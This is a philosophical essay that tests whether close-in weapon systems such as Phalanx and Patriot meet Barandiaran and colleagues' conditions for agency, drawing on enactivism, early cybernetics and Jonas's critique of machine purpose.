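Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition of an agent has two clauses, and the first covers individuality. It says nothing about a skin or a casing. It starts from processes, such as chemical reactions or habits, and asks which of them keep one another going:

1. Every process in the network depends on at least one other process in it and enables at least one other. Cut off from the network, each would tend to run down or die out.
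2. The system's environment consists of the outside processes that affect the network and that the network affects.
3. The network needs certain conditions, which its own make-up determines, and these depend in turn on the environment.

A network that fits this description is a self-maintaining organisation, even if it relies on outside supplies, as every cell does. Something is part of the organisation only if the dependence between them is mutual. A plant depends on sunlight, but sunlight is not part of the plant, because the sun would shine whether or not the plant were there.

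Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives the minimal example of a simple forerunner of a living cell. Substance A turns into B and waste. B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C combines with food to make two units of A, so each turn of the cycle replaces the A it used and adds another. The membrane molecules assemble into a wall that holds everything together and controls what enters and leaves. Without the wall, the substances would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The wall would also decay if the reactions stopped, because nothing would replace the molecules it loses.

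Barandiaran also distinguishes two ways that things hold together. A rock is a conservative structure, and the forces between its parts keep it intact until something breaks it. A hurricane is a dissipative structure. It lasts only while energy and matter flow through it, and its pattern helps keep them flowing. A candle flame is similar, since its heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour supplies the heat.

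The steel of a Phalanx holds together the way a rock does, so by this standard the flame is closer to being an individual than the gun is. But the flame is still not an agent. Barandiaran grants that a tornado has a rudimentary self but points out that it can't do anything to survive when the weather changes.

### Phalanx, part by part

The clause concerns processes, so the question for each part is what its activity depends on and what it sustains in return. The table includes the supplies and people that the mount relies on.

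| Part or supply | What its activity depends on | What it keeps going in the mount |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | Ammunition, compressed air, the computer's commands | Nothing: firing uses up rounds and wears the barrels |
| Radars | Electricity, cooling | The flow of data to the computer |
| Computer | Electricity, cooling | The aiming and firing of the gun |
| Cooling | Seawater from the ship | The radars and the computer |
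| Electricity | The ship's generators | Almost everything |
| Ammunition | Sailors who load it | The gun's fire |
| Maintenance crew | Food, spare parts, the Navy | Everything, over months and years |

A Phalanx needs only modest supplies from outside. General Dynamics OTS's *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a product brochure, lists 18 kilowatts of electricity while the system searches, 70 while it tracks, and 20 gallons (76 litres) of seawater a minute. But dependence runs almost entirely one way, from the sailors and generators to the fired rounds, rather than in a loop as in the simple cell. The ship's generators run whether or not the mount is switched on, and firing the gun keeps nothing else in the mount running.

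The processes in closed-loop spotting influence one another but do not keep one another running, so it is not an exception. If the correction failed, the gun could still fire, only less accurately, and if the gun jammed, the radar would keep searching. No part of the mount makes or repairs another, so a worn barrel stays worn until a technician replaces it.

The land version of Phalanx shows that a machine can be self-contained without being self-maintaining. Its trailer carries a generator and, according to Defense Industry Daily, its own cooling water, so two supplies that were external now fall within the system's boundary. But the generator does not depend on the gun and would work just as well powering other equipment.

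The case for calling Patriot an individual is even weaker, because its parts are physically separate and nothing in the machinery dictates that a battery should have eight launchers. It is also unclear whether a missile in flight, which the ground computer is still steering, is part of the system or just a projectile the system has fired.

### The cooling loop

Computing and cooling, two processes inside the mount, might be a better candidate. Electronics overheat unless something carries the heat away, so if the computer also regulated the cooling, each process would keep the other running. That resembles, on a small scale, what the first clause describes.

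Ordinary naval practice does not quite fit this description. *Type I Liquid-Cooling System*, part of a Navy manual on shipboard electronics in general, describes pumps that send distilled water to the equipment and a heat exchanger in which seawater cools that water. A valve keeps the distilled water's temperature steady by diverting some of it around the exchanger. According to *Liquid Cooling Systems*, from the same manual, the seawater comes from a pump in the ship's engineering spaces, so the equipment depends on the ship for much of its cooling.

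The case is harder if the computer drives a valve that controls the whole flow of coolant, and a spring moves the valve when the computer stops. If the spring opens the valve, the coolant keeps flowing, so the cooling did not need the computer and the pair fails the clause. If the spring closes the valve, the cooling stops too. Each process then depends on the other, enables the other and stops without it, so the pair meets the clause as worded. It still relies on outside power and water, but the clause allows outside supplies.

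It would be odd if swapping a spring could turn machinery into an individual. The computer can also run without the gun, the radars or the ammunition, so these would fall outside the loop. The resulting individual would be the wrong one, since it would include only the computer and its plumbing, and the gun would be part of its environment.

The usual remedy is to require precariousness, a term from enactivism, which explains minds by how living bodies maintain themselves and act. A process is precarious if it stops or runs down once the rest of the network no longer supports it. The clause already includes this requirement, and the computer and its cooling meet it in a weak sense, since both stop. But the equipment survives, and a technician could restore the power a month later and restart it. A cell whose chemistry stops at its normal temperature soon cannot be restarted, because that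 chemistry was replacing parts that constantly break down. Frozen bacteria can revive, but only because the cold also slows the decay.

A stronger version of the demand would therefore require that the *capacity* for the process also decays, and that the network's own activity restores it. This need not involve making material parts, which matters because Barandiaran and colleagues want to allow for networks of habits as well as of chemicals. A habit fades without exercise, so exercising it helps to maintain it, whereas a program does not fade through disuse. The stronger version admits the cell and the habit but excludes the cooling loop. It fits the purpose of the clause better, although the wording also permits the weaker version.

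### Could any artefact qualify?

Even if one cooling loop fails the test, other machines might pass. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that even a physical Turing machine, a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can have the closed organisation that enactivists require. They briefly add that someone could design a precarious one.

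iCog's *Enactivism computation and autonomy* argues that computers are not precarious because they rely on their creators for maintenance. This is the usual reason for doubting that an interceptor is an individual in its own right, but it conflates being precarious with maintaining oneself. A neglected Phalanx certainly deteriorates in salt air, though it does nothing itself to slow the deterioration.

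In the 2025 paper, Barandiaran keeps the three conditions and deals with machines in a footnote, arguing that robots are a poor starting point for explaining agency because they need humans for their design and continued existence. Barandiaran promises in the footnote to return to robots at the end of the paper, but does not.

An interceptor's need for continual upkeep by others is a more serious objection to counting it as an individual than its need for a designer. The 2009 paper allows that an agent may depend heavily on others while it develops, as a kitten does. Having had a designer should not disqualify a machine either, provided that it can later keep itself going.

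The dispute remains open. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes two camps. The strict camp ties autonomy to metabolism and so tends to exclude present-day artefacts, while the softer camp accepts synthetic forms of self-maintenance. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) requires a system to produce itself "or at least" sustain itself, and concludes that language models do neither.

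Some designers now aim at the softer standard. *OpenLife* (2026) takes the idea that a lifelike agent acts to help keep itself in existence and applies it to agents based on language models. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes a cryptographic identity for a software agent on a public blockchain. By the 2009 standard, such an identity would count only if the agent's own activity maintained it, as a cell's activity maintains its membrane; otherwise it would be more like a serial number, which only labels an object.

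A Phalanx is not an individual in its own right by either camp's standard, because it neither produces nor sustains itself. This conclusion is fairly firm, even though the general question about artefacts is not settled.

### Widening the boundary to the crew

Perhaps the boundary should be drawn around the ship and its crew rather than around the gun mount alone. On a warship at sea, engineers run the generators, the generators power the galley, and the cooks feed the engineers. Sailors repair and load the gun, and the gun may shoot down a missile that would have sunk the ship. The crew and the equipment thus depend on each other. The ship still needs fuel, food and spare parts from outside, but a cell also takes in food. A ship with its crew comes much closer to meeting the first clause than the mount does, and so does a Patriot battery with its soldiers.

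In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) examines whether groups and human-machine systems can be agents, and reports John Mingers's objection to the idea that groups produce themselves. Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can belong to several groups at once and can leave without ceasing to function, as when a navigator goes ashore.

One reply, which Tomczyk takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, is that a group consists of acts of communication, not people. We could likewise list a ship's duties, instead of its sailors, as its parts. Navigation does stop if every qualified person leaves. But then whether the ship is an individual depends on which list we make. Formal definitions of agency make this kind of choice explicit.

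The answer also depends on the time span. A crew can keep a ship running for a patrol, but over thirty years the ship depends on dockyards and recruiting offices. The Navy as a whole is a better candidate because it trains its own sailors and arranges for new ships. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, observe that institutions outlast their members and suggest that some may qualify as agents. Barandiaran also counts governments among real agents. Neither paper develops the claim in nearly as much detail as the chemical example, so it is plausible but not well established.

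Widening the boundary can look like cheating. Tomczyk describes how the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins widens it in the case of a kitten warmed by its mother. If we treat the cat family as one system, the warming comes from inside, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. The first clause limits this somewhat, because anyone who proposes a larger boundary still has to show that the processes inside it need one another. The mother's milk dries up if nothing suckles, but the mother herself doesn't run down without the kitten.

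### Agent, organ or tool?

If a ship and its crew together are an agent, the gun on deck is not an agent merely because it is part of the ship, just as a hand is not an agent merely because it is part of a person. The gun might be an organ. A heart and the rest of the body sustain each other, and a gun and crew do something similar on a ship under constant attack. The comparison is weaker in peacetime, when the ship can sail for years without firing the gun, or even without carrying it. A heart also soon becomes useless outside a body, while a Phalanx can be stored in a warehouse and later installed on another ship.

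Stapleton and Froese ask whether a body "confiscates" the agency that a single cell might have if it lived alone, for instance when it makes the cell destroy itself for the good of the whole. An interceptor has no agency of its own for the crew to confiscate, so "tool" seems the better word. However, Barandiaran and colleagues leave open both the status of tools and whether things that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it.

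Tomczyk would go further and include the tool in the agent. When a person and a device continually affect each other during a task, they form one extended system, and that system can meet all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts that it meets them because of the living person. The argument therefore supports counting the soldier and the Patriot console together as one agent, but it does not show that the console contributes any individuality of its own.

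Tomczyk's argument also has the odd consequence that the case for counting an interceptor as part of an agent is strongest when the interceptor does the least on its own. The argument relies on a continual exchange between soldier and computer, which occurs when Patriot's crew identify tracks and order launches themselves. That exchange largely stops when a Phalanx fires in automatic mode and the crew mostly watch.

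## Is the interceptor the source of what it does?

The second condition for agency, interactional asymmetry, concerns the difference between doing something and undergoing it. In automatic mode, a Phalanx looks like the source of the shooting because it turns and fires while its crew watch. But a Phalanx is not an individual in its own right, so we can apply the condition only provisionally, by treating the mount as one system.

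Barandiaran and colleagues consider three accounts of what makes a system the source of an interaction. They reject the two based on energy and statistical influence, and settle on a third, which they call modulation.

### Who supplies the energy?

Other theorists had proposed that an agent gathers and directs the energy for what it does. On this view, a cell acts when it uses energy to pump charged particles through its membrane, but not when it bursts because water floods into it.

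A gliding bird is a counterexample to the view that the source of an action is whatever supplies its energy. The wind carries the bird, which spends very little energy but steers with slight movements of its wings. On this view, the source of the flight would be the wind, not the bird. We could reply that the wing movements cause the flight, but then "cause" no longer means "supply the energy". A Patriot missile raises the same problem once its rocket motor has burned out, because it then coasts towards the target and small corrections steer it.

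A Phalanx gets its energy from the ship's generators, which supply about 70 kilowatts while it tracks a target, and from the propellant in its rounds. If each projectile weighs 100 grams, it leaves the barrel with about 60 kilojoules of kinetic energy. At 75 rounds a second, that is about 4.5 megawatts, some 65 times the electrical supply. Most of the energy in an engagement therefore comes from the propellant, which is stored inside the mount.

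However, sailors load the ammunition that stores this energy. If storing the energy were enough, a land mine would count as the source of its own explosion. The theorists require the system to channel energy into processes that help it keep channelling energy, as a cell does, whereas firing a gun only uses energy up.

### Who influences whom?

Another approach is to record how the system and its surroundings change, and work out which better predicts later changes in the other. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such measures usually assume the statistical pattern stays the same over time, which is often false. They also compare a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. Apart from a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the statistics would hardly distinguish them without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

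A round that leaves the gun because of a short circuit follows the same path as one the computer fired. A test range could supply the large sample needed. The bigger problem is that the interceptor and the missile influence each other. When a missile arrives after months of quiet, the gun turns, so the arrival predicts what the gun does. A few seconds later, the gun's fire predicts what happens to the missile.

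A model in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the source is the side with more influence. The model controller has a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, and has to match its output to a random challenge with two possible values. If no part makes errors, the controller succeeds every time, even though one bit of information passes in each direction and neither direction dominates.

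LuValle and colleagues then reverse the controller's rule, so that it does the opposite of what the challenge requires. With error rates of 10% in the sensor, 5% in the internal channel and 10% in the actuator, the original controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the reversed one 21.2%. The information measures are identical for both, at 0.53 bits in each direction. A gun that spared every missile and fired at everything harmless would therefore score the same on these measures as one that worked. They also prove that a controller can beat chance at this task only if some information passes through every stage, but a gun can meet that requirement whether or not it is the source of what it does.

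*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) adds the requirement that an agent have choice, meaning that the available state does not fully determine its action. The action must also change what happens next, and the uncertainty in predicting forwards in time must differ from the uncertainty in predicting backwards. Whether a Phalanx has choice in this sense depends on what we include in the state. If the state includes the tracks, the settings and the program, the Phalanx has no choice over when to fire. The deliberate scatter of its rounds would count towards choice if it is random, but then a shakier barrel would make the gun more of an agent, which would be strange.

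### Changing the terms of the interaction

The bird and the diver have something in common that neither energy nor statistics captures. Each makes a small change that alters how the surroundings will act on it. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation and describe it with three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E)$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E)$$

$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \subset Q$$

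The first equation gives the rate at which the system's state changes, and the second gives the same for the environment. The rules for these changes, *F* and *G*, each depend on both states, so the system and the environment affect each other, and there is no asymmetry so far. The third equation introduces one through *H*, a rule by which the system's state changes some of the conditions under which the two interact. Δ*p* is the size of that change.

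| Symbol | Meaning | Diver | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | State of the system | Posture and muscle tension | Tracks in the computer, motor currents |
| *E* | State of the environment | Ground, air and water | The missile's position, speed and condition |
| *Q* | All the conditions that shape the interaction | Standing at the edge, gravity | Where the barrels point, whether the gun is firing, the mode, the speed limits |
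| *p* | The conditions in *Q* that the system changes | Whether the feet are on the ground | Where the barrels point, whether the gun is firing |
| *T* | The interval in which it changes them | The jump | Parts of the engagement |

The diver's muscles do very little work compared with gravity, but they take the diver from standing on rock to free fall. The same movements a few metres back from the edge would produce only a hop, because the other conditions in *Q* are different. From this dependence on surrounding conditions, McGann concludes in *Situated Agency* (2014) that agency arises in the interaction between agent and environment, not inside the agent.

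Opening fire resembles the jump. Until then, the gun and the missile affect each other only through weak radar waves, but afterwards the gun is firing 75 rounds a second at the missile. If the drum is empty, the computer's command to fire has no effect.

The missile triggers all this, but that does not count against the gun, because the equations allow the missile to affect *p* by way of *S*. Its echoes change the tracks in the computer, which then turns the mount and opens fire. Food affects a bacterium's swimming in the same indirect way. If a nearby explosion knocked the barrels aside, the environment would be changing *p* directly, and the movement would not be the gun's modulation.

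The crew's choice of mode belongs in *Q* but not in *p*, because the mount never changes it. The mode does affect what *p* contains. In automatic mode, *p* includes the direction of the barrels and whether the gun is firing, but in manual mode it includes only the direction. Barandiaran and colleagues allow other systems, including other agents, to change conditions that the agent cannot change, so the crew's control over the mode does not disqualify the gun.

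They also require a system to modulate its interaction with its environment systematically and repeatedly. This excludes a land mine, which does so only once, but not a thermostat, which changes how a room gains heat whenever it switches the boiler on or off. An interceptor could therefore pass this test without meeting a very demanding standard.

### Does it matter who started it?

A gun that modulates an engagement still fires only when an outside event triggers it. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the condition that an agent be the source of what it does to language models, and find that the models meet it only partially because they are reactive. A prompt starts the model, which then follows a fixed path to the next output, even if chance plays some part. The path becomes less fixed when the model's outputs are fed back as inputs, particularly in systems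 that add memory and tools.

A Phalanx is not entirely passive, since it searches the sky and moves from one target to the next without a new order. It fires only in reaction to a target, but that hardly settles whether it is the source of its firing. A deer that runs only when it sees a wolf is also reacting, and we still say that the deer runs. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish automatic systems, which carry out complicated operations without human help, from autonomous ones, which define their own identity and norms. By that distinction, a Phalanx in automatic mode is automatic but not autonomous.

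In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) use the asymmetry condition mainly to explain how an act begins. We can trace a movement back from muscles to motor neurons to the motor cortex, with no obvious place to stop. They propose that a higher level of organisation, with its own laws, sets a target, and feedback moves the body until it reaches that target. When the target changes, movement begins again.

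A Phalanx does something similar when its computer selects the next track and the motors start to turn. But the computer picks the new target from a ranked list of radar tracks, so the causes of the switch trace back to the missiles, outside the gun. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts in the sense that debates about free will require. A Phalanx reaches only the first, because it changes targets without changing its goal. Minimal agency requires far less than the fourth level, so failing to reach that level does not show that the gun fails the 2009 condition.

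### Parameter or variable?

The table above treats the direction of the barrels as a parameter, one of the conditions that shape the interaction. An engineer simulating the gun would more likely treat it as a variable, with an equation for how fast the motors turn the mount. The direction would then belong to *S*, and turning would fall under the first equation, not the third. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the choice between parameter and variable is often the modeller's and that a more principled account is desirable. They note that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot be rewritten as variables, but this helps little with the angle of a gun.

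As a rough guide, parameters stay fixed while other things change. Firing fits this fairly well, since the gun is off, then on for some seconds, then off again. Closed-loop spotting fits badly because the aim changes continually in response to the rounds and the missile, as the first two equations describe. Spotting is therefore the weakest example of modulation, although it looks the most like a marksman's skill. During spotting, it may even be hard to separate the gun from the target. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) models an agent that senses and affects its environment, and finds that when the two are more strongly coupled, the most integrated unit is sometimes the agent and environment together.

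Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables we choose. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. If a model of the Phalanx contains only "a missile arrives" and "the gun fires", the gun looks like the wall. If the model also includes the tracks, the filter and the mode, the computer's state determines when the gun fires.

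The smaller of these two models is worse, however, because it cannot explain why the gun holds fire when an airliner flies away from the ship. Any model that explains this must include something about how the computer processes the track. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers in some cases, and firing does not seem to be one of them. Turning the mount is a less clear case. The same doubt arises for a bacterium, whose swimming a biologist can also describe entirely with variables, so the doubt is no reason to treat machines differently from organisms.

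One alternative is to compare the complexity of the agent and its environment. *Adaptivity* (Barandiaran and Moreno, 2008) suggests that in an active process, the agent's internal variables are more differentiated and better integrated than those of its environment. A Phalanx is more complex than a mortar shell, but an advanced anti-ship missile has its own radar and computer. The gun might therefore count as the source of the interaction when it shoots at the shell but not when it shoots at the missile.

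### The computer and the rest of the gun

Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the regulation must come from the system as a whole. If one part regulates the rest by a fixed norm, regardless of the system's current state and organisation, it acts as an external constraint. The computer in a Phalanx fits this description well. Its threat filter applies the same tests whether the barrels are new or worn and whether the drum is full or nearly empty. On this stricter requirement, one component aims and fires the others, so the aiming and firing are not actions of the mount as a whole.

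Animals have such components too. When somebody touches a hot stove, a nerve pathway through the spinal cord pulls the hand back before the person can decide anything. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about reflexes. We could accept that pulling the hand back is not an action and classify it with the Parkinson's tremor. That would preserve the requirement without departing much from ordinary language.

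Bacteria are harder to rule out as agents. *Escherichia coli* finds sugar through a signalling pathway that measures whether the concentration is rising and adjusts the rotation of its flagella, the filaments it swims with. According to Barandiaran and Moreno, this pathway works independently of the basic metabolism, but the bacterium is still a clear case of an adaptive agent. They also say adaptivity requires a partly separate regulator, because whatever detects and corrects a harmful tendency has to be distinct from the processes it corrects. The two papers share an author and appeared a year apart, yet one requires the kind of specialised regulator that the footnote in the other seems to forbid. The conflict doesn't arise for the bacterium in the 2009 table, because its metabolism guides its swimming.

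Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, tests the definition on a simulated robot. The robot's sensors and motors connect to a medium in which patterns of sensing and moving strengthen with repetition and fade with disuse, like habits. Egbert argues that some of these patterns are individuals and that they adapt to changes in ways that help them persist. He compares this with both metabolism-guided and metabolism-independent swimming in bacteria. Such a habit needs no separate controller, because the pattern steers the robot in ways that keep the pattern going. Asymmetry is hard to separate here from the question of where norms come from.

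The footnote is more plausible if it allows specialised regulators that remain tied to the rest of the system. Barandiaran and Moreno require only relative decoupling within an otherwise integrated organism. The bacterium's metabolism makes the proteins in its signalling pathway, and a person can override the reflex to drop a hot dish if dropping it would be worse. The computer in a Phalanx has few such ties, because the rest of the mount supplies it with data but does not maintain it or change its rules.

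Having a controller therefore does not prevent the gun from being the source of what it does, but the controller's few ties to the rest of the mount weaken the claim that the mount as a whole drives itself. The Phalanx fails the individuality criterion for largely the same reason. If we provisionally treat it as one system, we can still make the weaker claim that a Phalanx in automatic mode modulates its interaction with a missile, much as a thermostat does with a room. This claim is fairly secure for opening and ceasing fire, less so for turning the mount, and doubtful for closed-loop spotting. In manual mode, the most secure part of the claim applies to the operator instead, as it does in Patriot when a soldier must order the launch.

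If a designer programmed the gun's computer to fire more sparingly as the drum emptied or the barrels wore out, there would be a stronger case that the gun is the source of what it does. The regulation would then depend on the condition of the whole mount, although the designer would still have chosen the goal of saving ammunition.

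## Whose goal does an interceptor pursue?

When a Phalanx misses a missile, it fails by the Navy's standard, but the third condition for agency, normativity, requires that it also be able to fail by a standard of its own. Scholars have disputed since the 1940s whether any machine can do this, usually with a weapon as the example.

### The target-seeking torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to work out where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between the present state and an intended one. For the gun, this was the gap between the aircraft and the exploding shells, and closed-loop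 spotting in a Phalanx closes much the same gap.

Wiener and Bigelow then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in turning this idea into a general classification. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object only through what it does to its surroundings and what they do to it. They deliberately ignore its internal structure. Their classification depends on four questions:

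1. Is the behaviour active? It is if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown object behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird.
2. Is it purposeful? It is if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
3. Does it use feedback? It does if signals from the goal correct the object while it is acting. A frog that strikes at a fly moves too fast for its eyes to guide the strike.
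4. Does it predict? An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. The cat needs only a first-order prediction, of one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target needs a second-order prediction, because the stone's path matters too.

A torpedo that seeks its target counts as intrinsically purposeful. An ordinary gun does not, because people can fire it at random and it still works perfectly well as a gun. A clock doesn't either, since its hands move in an orderly way but towards no final condition. Applied to guns, the classification gives these results:

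| Weapon | Active? | Purposeful? | Feedback from the target? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun without fire control | Yes: the propellant supplies the energy | No | No | None |
| Gun with an anti-aircraft predictor | Yes | Yes | Only until the shell leaves the barrel | Second-order: aircraft and shell |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | Throughout the burst | Second-order: missile and rounds |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Yes | Yes | Until impact | None, or first-order if it steers ahead of the ship |

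On this view, adding a fire-control system to a gun gives it a purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the words "may be interpreted" in their definition are vague, but they deny that purpose is merely a matter of interpretation. When we lift a glass of water, we choose the goal, not each muscle contraction. Similarly, a Phalanx's computer selects a target, and its motors receive whatever currents will point the gun at it.

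They also describe how feedback can go wrong. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects back and swings more widely each time until it misses. Similarly, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, brings a glass to the mouth, the hand shakes more and more until the water spills. Closed-loop spotting runs the same risk because, at the start of a burst, the computer has to wait more than a second before it can measure a correction's effect.

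The shaking hand differs from the Parkinson's tremor, which Barandiaran and colleagues use as an example of movement without a norm, because the patient who spills the water was trying to drink and failed. The 1943 analysis treats the patient and the oscillating machine alike, since neither reaches its goal. It leaves open whether missing the goal matters to the machine as it does to a thirsty person.

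### Which outcome is the goal?

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 paper's definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor points out that a still object would then be behaving whenever the things around it moved. By this definition, a Phalanx with its power off would be behaving while a missile flew towards it. This flaw is easy to fix, for example by counting only changes that the object itself produces.

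The word "correlation" causes more trouble, because the definition of a goal depends on it, but Rosenblueth and colleagues use it only once and never define it. Taylor takes it in its ordinary sense of a mutual relation between two things, and on that reading almost any outcome could be a goal. Whether the gun destroys the missile a mile out or the missile hits the ship, the missile ends up in a definite relation to the gun in space and time. We call destroying the missile the goal because we know why the Navy bought the gun. Taylor doubts that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes like this one.

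Feedback provides part of an answer. If a machine corrects departures from some condition, we can call that condition its goal, whatever its makers intended. An engineer who had never heard of the Navy could disturb the Phalanx's barrels during a burst, watch them return, and conclude that the gun keeps reducing the gap between its rounds and the object it is tracking. The gun has no such feedback for guiding a missile into the ship, so this test would not count that as its goal.

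But the goal the engineer finds is much narrower than protecting the ship. The gun reduces the gap between its rounds and the tracked object in the same way when that object is a friendly aircraft. If purpose means only control by feedback, the machine has the goal of bringing its rounds onto the tracked object, but not the Navy's goal of protecting the ship.

False tracks are a further problem for the definition. If the computer holds a track that matches no real object, the gun turns and fires just as it would at a missile, but there is nothing for it to reach a correlation with. People also search purposefully for things that are not there, such as keys they have left at the office. A definition of purpose as a relation to an actual object needs some way to include these cases.

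In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their answer to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that he seems to "emphatically object" to almost everything in the 1943 paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

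Whether a driver or an automatic control is steering the car might make no difference to the man on the road. He needs to know whether the car will swerve when he does, and he can work that out from the feedback in either case. It matters a great deal to the police, who would want the driver in one case and whoever set the controls and sent the car in the other. The example is a good defence of the 1943 method as a way of predicting a pursuit, but it does not help to decide whose purpose the pursuit is.

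According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply also changed the classification to allow for purposeful passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943, roulette had been their example of a machine designed to have no purpose. The revision is consistent with their definition, since a compass needle does end up in a definite relation to something else. But if a compass needle is purposeful, we learn little about a Phalanx by calling it purposeful too.

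### Jonas and the piloted torpedo

Hans Jonas, who contrasted the identity of an organism with the identity we accord to an artefact, took up the torpedo in the early 1950s. By then the 1943 paper had grown into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Jonas thought that cybernetics had nothing to tell us about the purposes of living things. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs the core of the critique, which we can set out in six steps:

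1. A machine that misses its goal misses ours. When a torpedo runs past a ship, the people who launched it have failed, and nothing has gone badly for the torpedo.
2. Suppose that a human pilot steers the torpedo. The purpose is then the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument for carrying it out.
3. Now replace the pilot with a regulator that connects sensors to the rudder. The regulator is a mechanical part, no more able than the rest of the torpedo to resist running down, so it has no purpose. Nor has a purpose suddenly passed to the torpedo as a whole.
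4. From the point of view of the commander who ordered the attack, the pilot and the regulator do the same job.
5. The commander's view shows only that the torpedo *serves* a purpose. Cybernetics confuses this with *having* one.
6. Only something with needs can have a purpose. A living body must keep taking in matter and energy if it is to go on existing, so it has a stake in what happens. A torpedo has none.

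The swap of pilot for regulator is a good argument against the 1943 method. If two torpedoes follow the same course and only one contains somebody with a purpose, an observer cannot tell from the course whether anything on board has a purpose. But the argument assumes that the two would go on behaving alike. A pilot might recognise a hospital ship and turn away, or lose heart and head for the shore. Somebody who judges purpose by behaviour could therefore answer that one attack is too little to judge by, and that an observer could tell the pilot from the regulator by watching both for longer and in more varied conditions.

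Jonas's claim that no part of the torpedo holds the purpose is weaker support. A pilot can want to sink a ship even though none of his nerve cells wants to. Jonas needs to show that the torpedo as a whole could not have a purpose, and he mostly asserts this. According to Sachs, Jonas thinks it makes no sense to transfer the purpose to the whole, since the torpedo can only ever be an instrument. Anyone who shares Wiener's view will think it does make sense. The opening claim, that a miss is our failure and not the machine's, has the same weakness, because it assumes that the torpedo has no goal of its own, which is what Jonas set out to prove.

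The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is useful, but one thing can do both. A guard dog serves its owner's purpose, and breeders chose its temperament for that job, but the dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting food. The torpedo pilot likewise serves the commander but has purposes the commander may not know about. Jonas therefore has to show both that a Phalanx serves the Navy and that it has no purpose of its own, and he tries to show the latter only in the step about need.

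Need is the most valuable part of the critique because it gives a positive criterion for having a purpose. A large error in a feedback loop is *bad* only if something is at stake, and feedback alone does not put anything at stake. Jonas therefore holds that feedback may be necessary for the kind of purpose organisms have, but is not sufficient.

Jonas goes further and claims that no mechanical account could explain need at all. He argues from our own experience. Because we are living bodies, we know from the inside what it is to depend on the world for our existence, and we recognise the same condition in a lion or a maple tree. A disembodied physicist who knew every law of physics would see particles temporarily gathered together and miss the organism. Dennett's Martians miss a pattern in behaviour that anybody could check by making predictions, whereas only a fellow creature could recognise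 what Jonas's physicist misses. On Jonas's account, then, we can examine an unfamiliar machine only by asking whether it strikes us as alive.

Sachs thinks that Jonas was right about feedback but wrong about mechanism. Sachs instead proposes the organisational approach from theoretical biology, on which a living thing has purposes because its structures channel energy and matter in ways that help maintain one another, and so the whole. A torpedo's control loop is also circular, since moving the rudder changes what the sensors pick up, but running the loop does not rebuild the rudder or the sensors. If this approach is right, we can look for need in how a system is built. Barandiaran and colleagues take the same general approach.

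### A norm of the system's own

Under the normativity condition, an agent can fail to do what a norm requires of it, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues, who use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases, say that a system *regulates* its interaction with its surroundings, rather than merely modulating it, when it acts to satisfy a norm. Barandiaran later wrote that in agents, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. This would exclude a compass needle, which the reply to Taylor had included, because the needle comes to rest at an equilibrium.

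The norm also has to be the system's own, not just a standard that suits observers. For the simplest organisms, the norm comes from the danger of breaking down. A cell breaks down unless its reactions run in certain ways, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, regardless of who is observing. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's claim about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

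Norms need not be so closely tied to survival or begin inside the individual. Social norms come largely from other people. But the individual still adopts them, acts on them and succeeds or fails, and the outcome has some effect on that individual.

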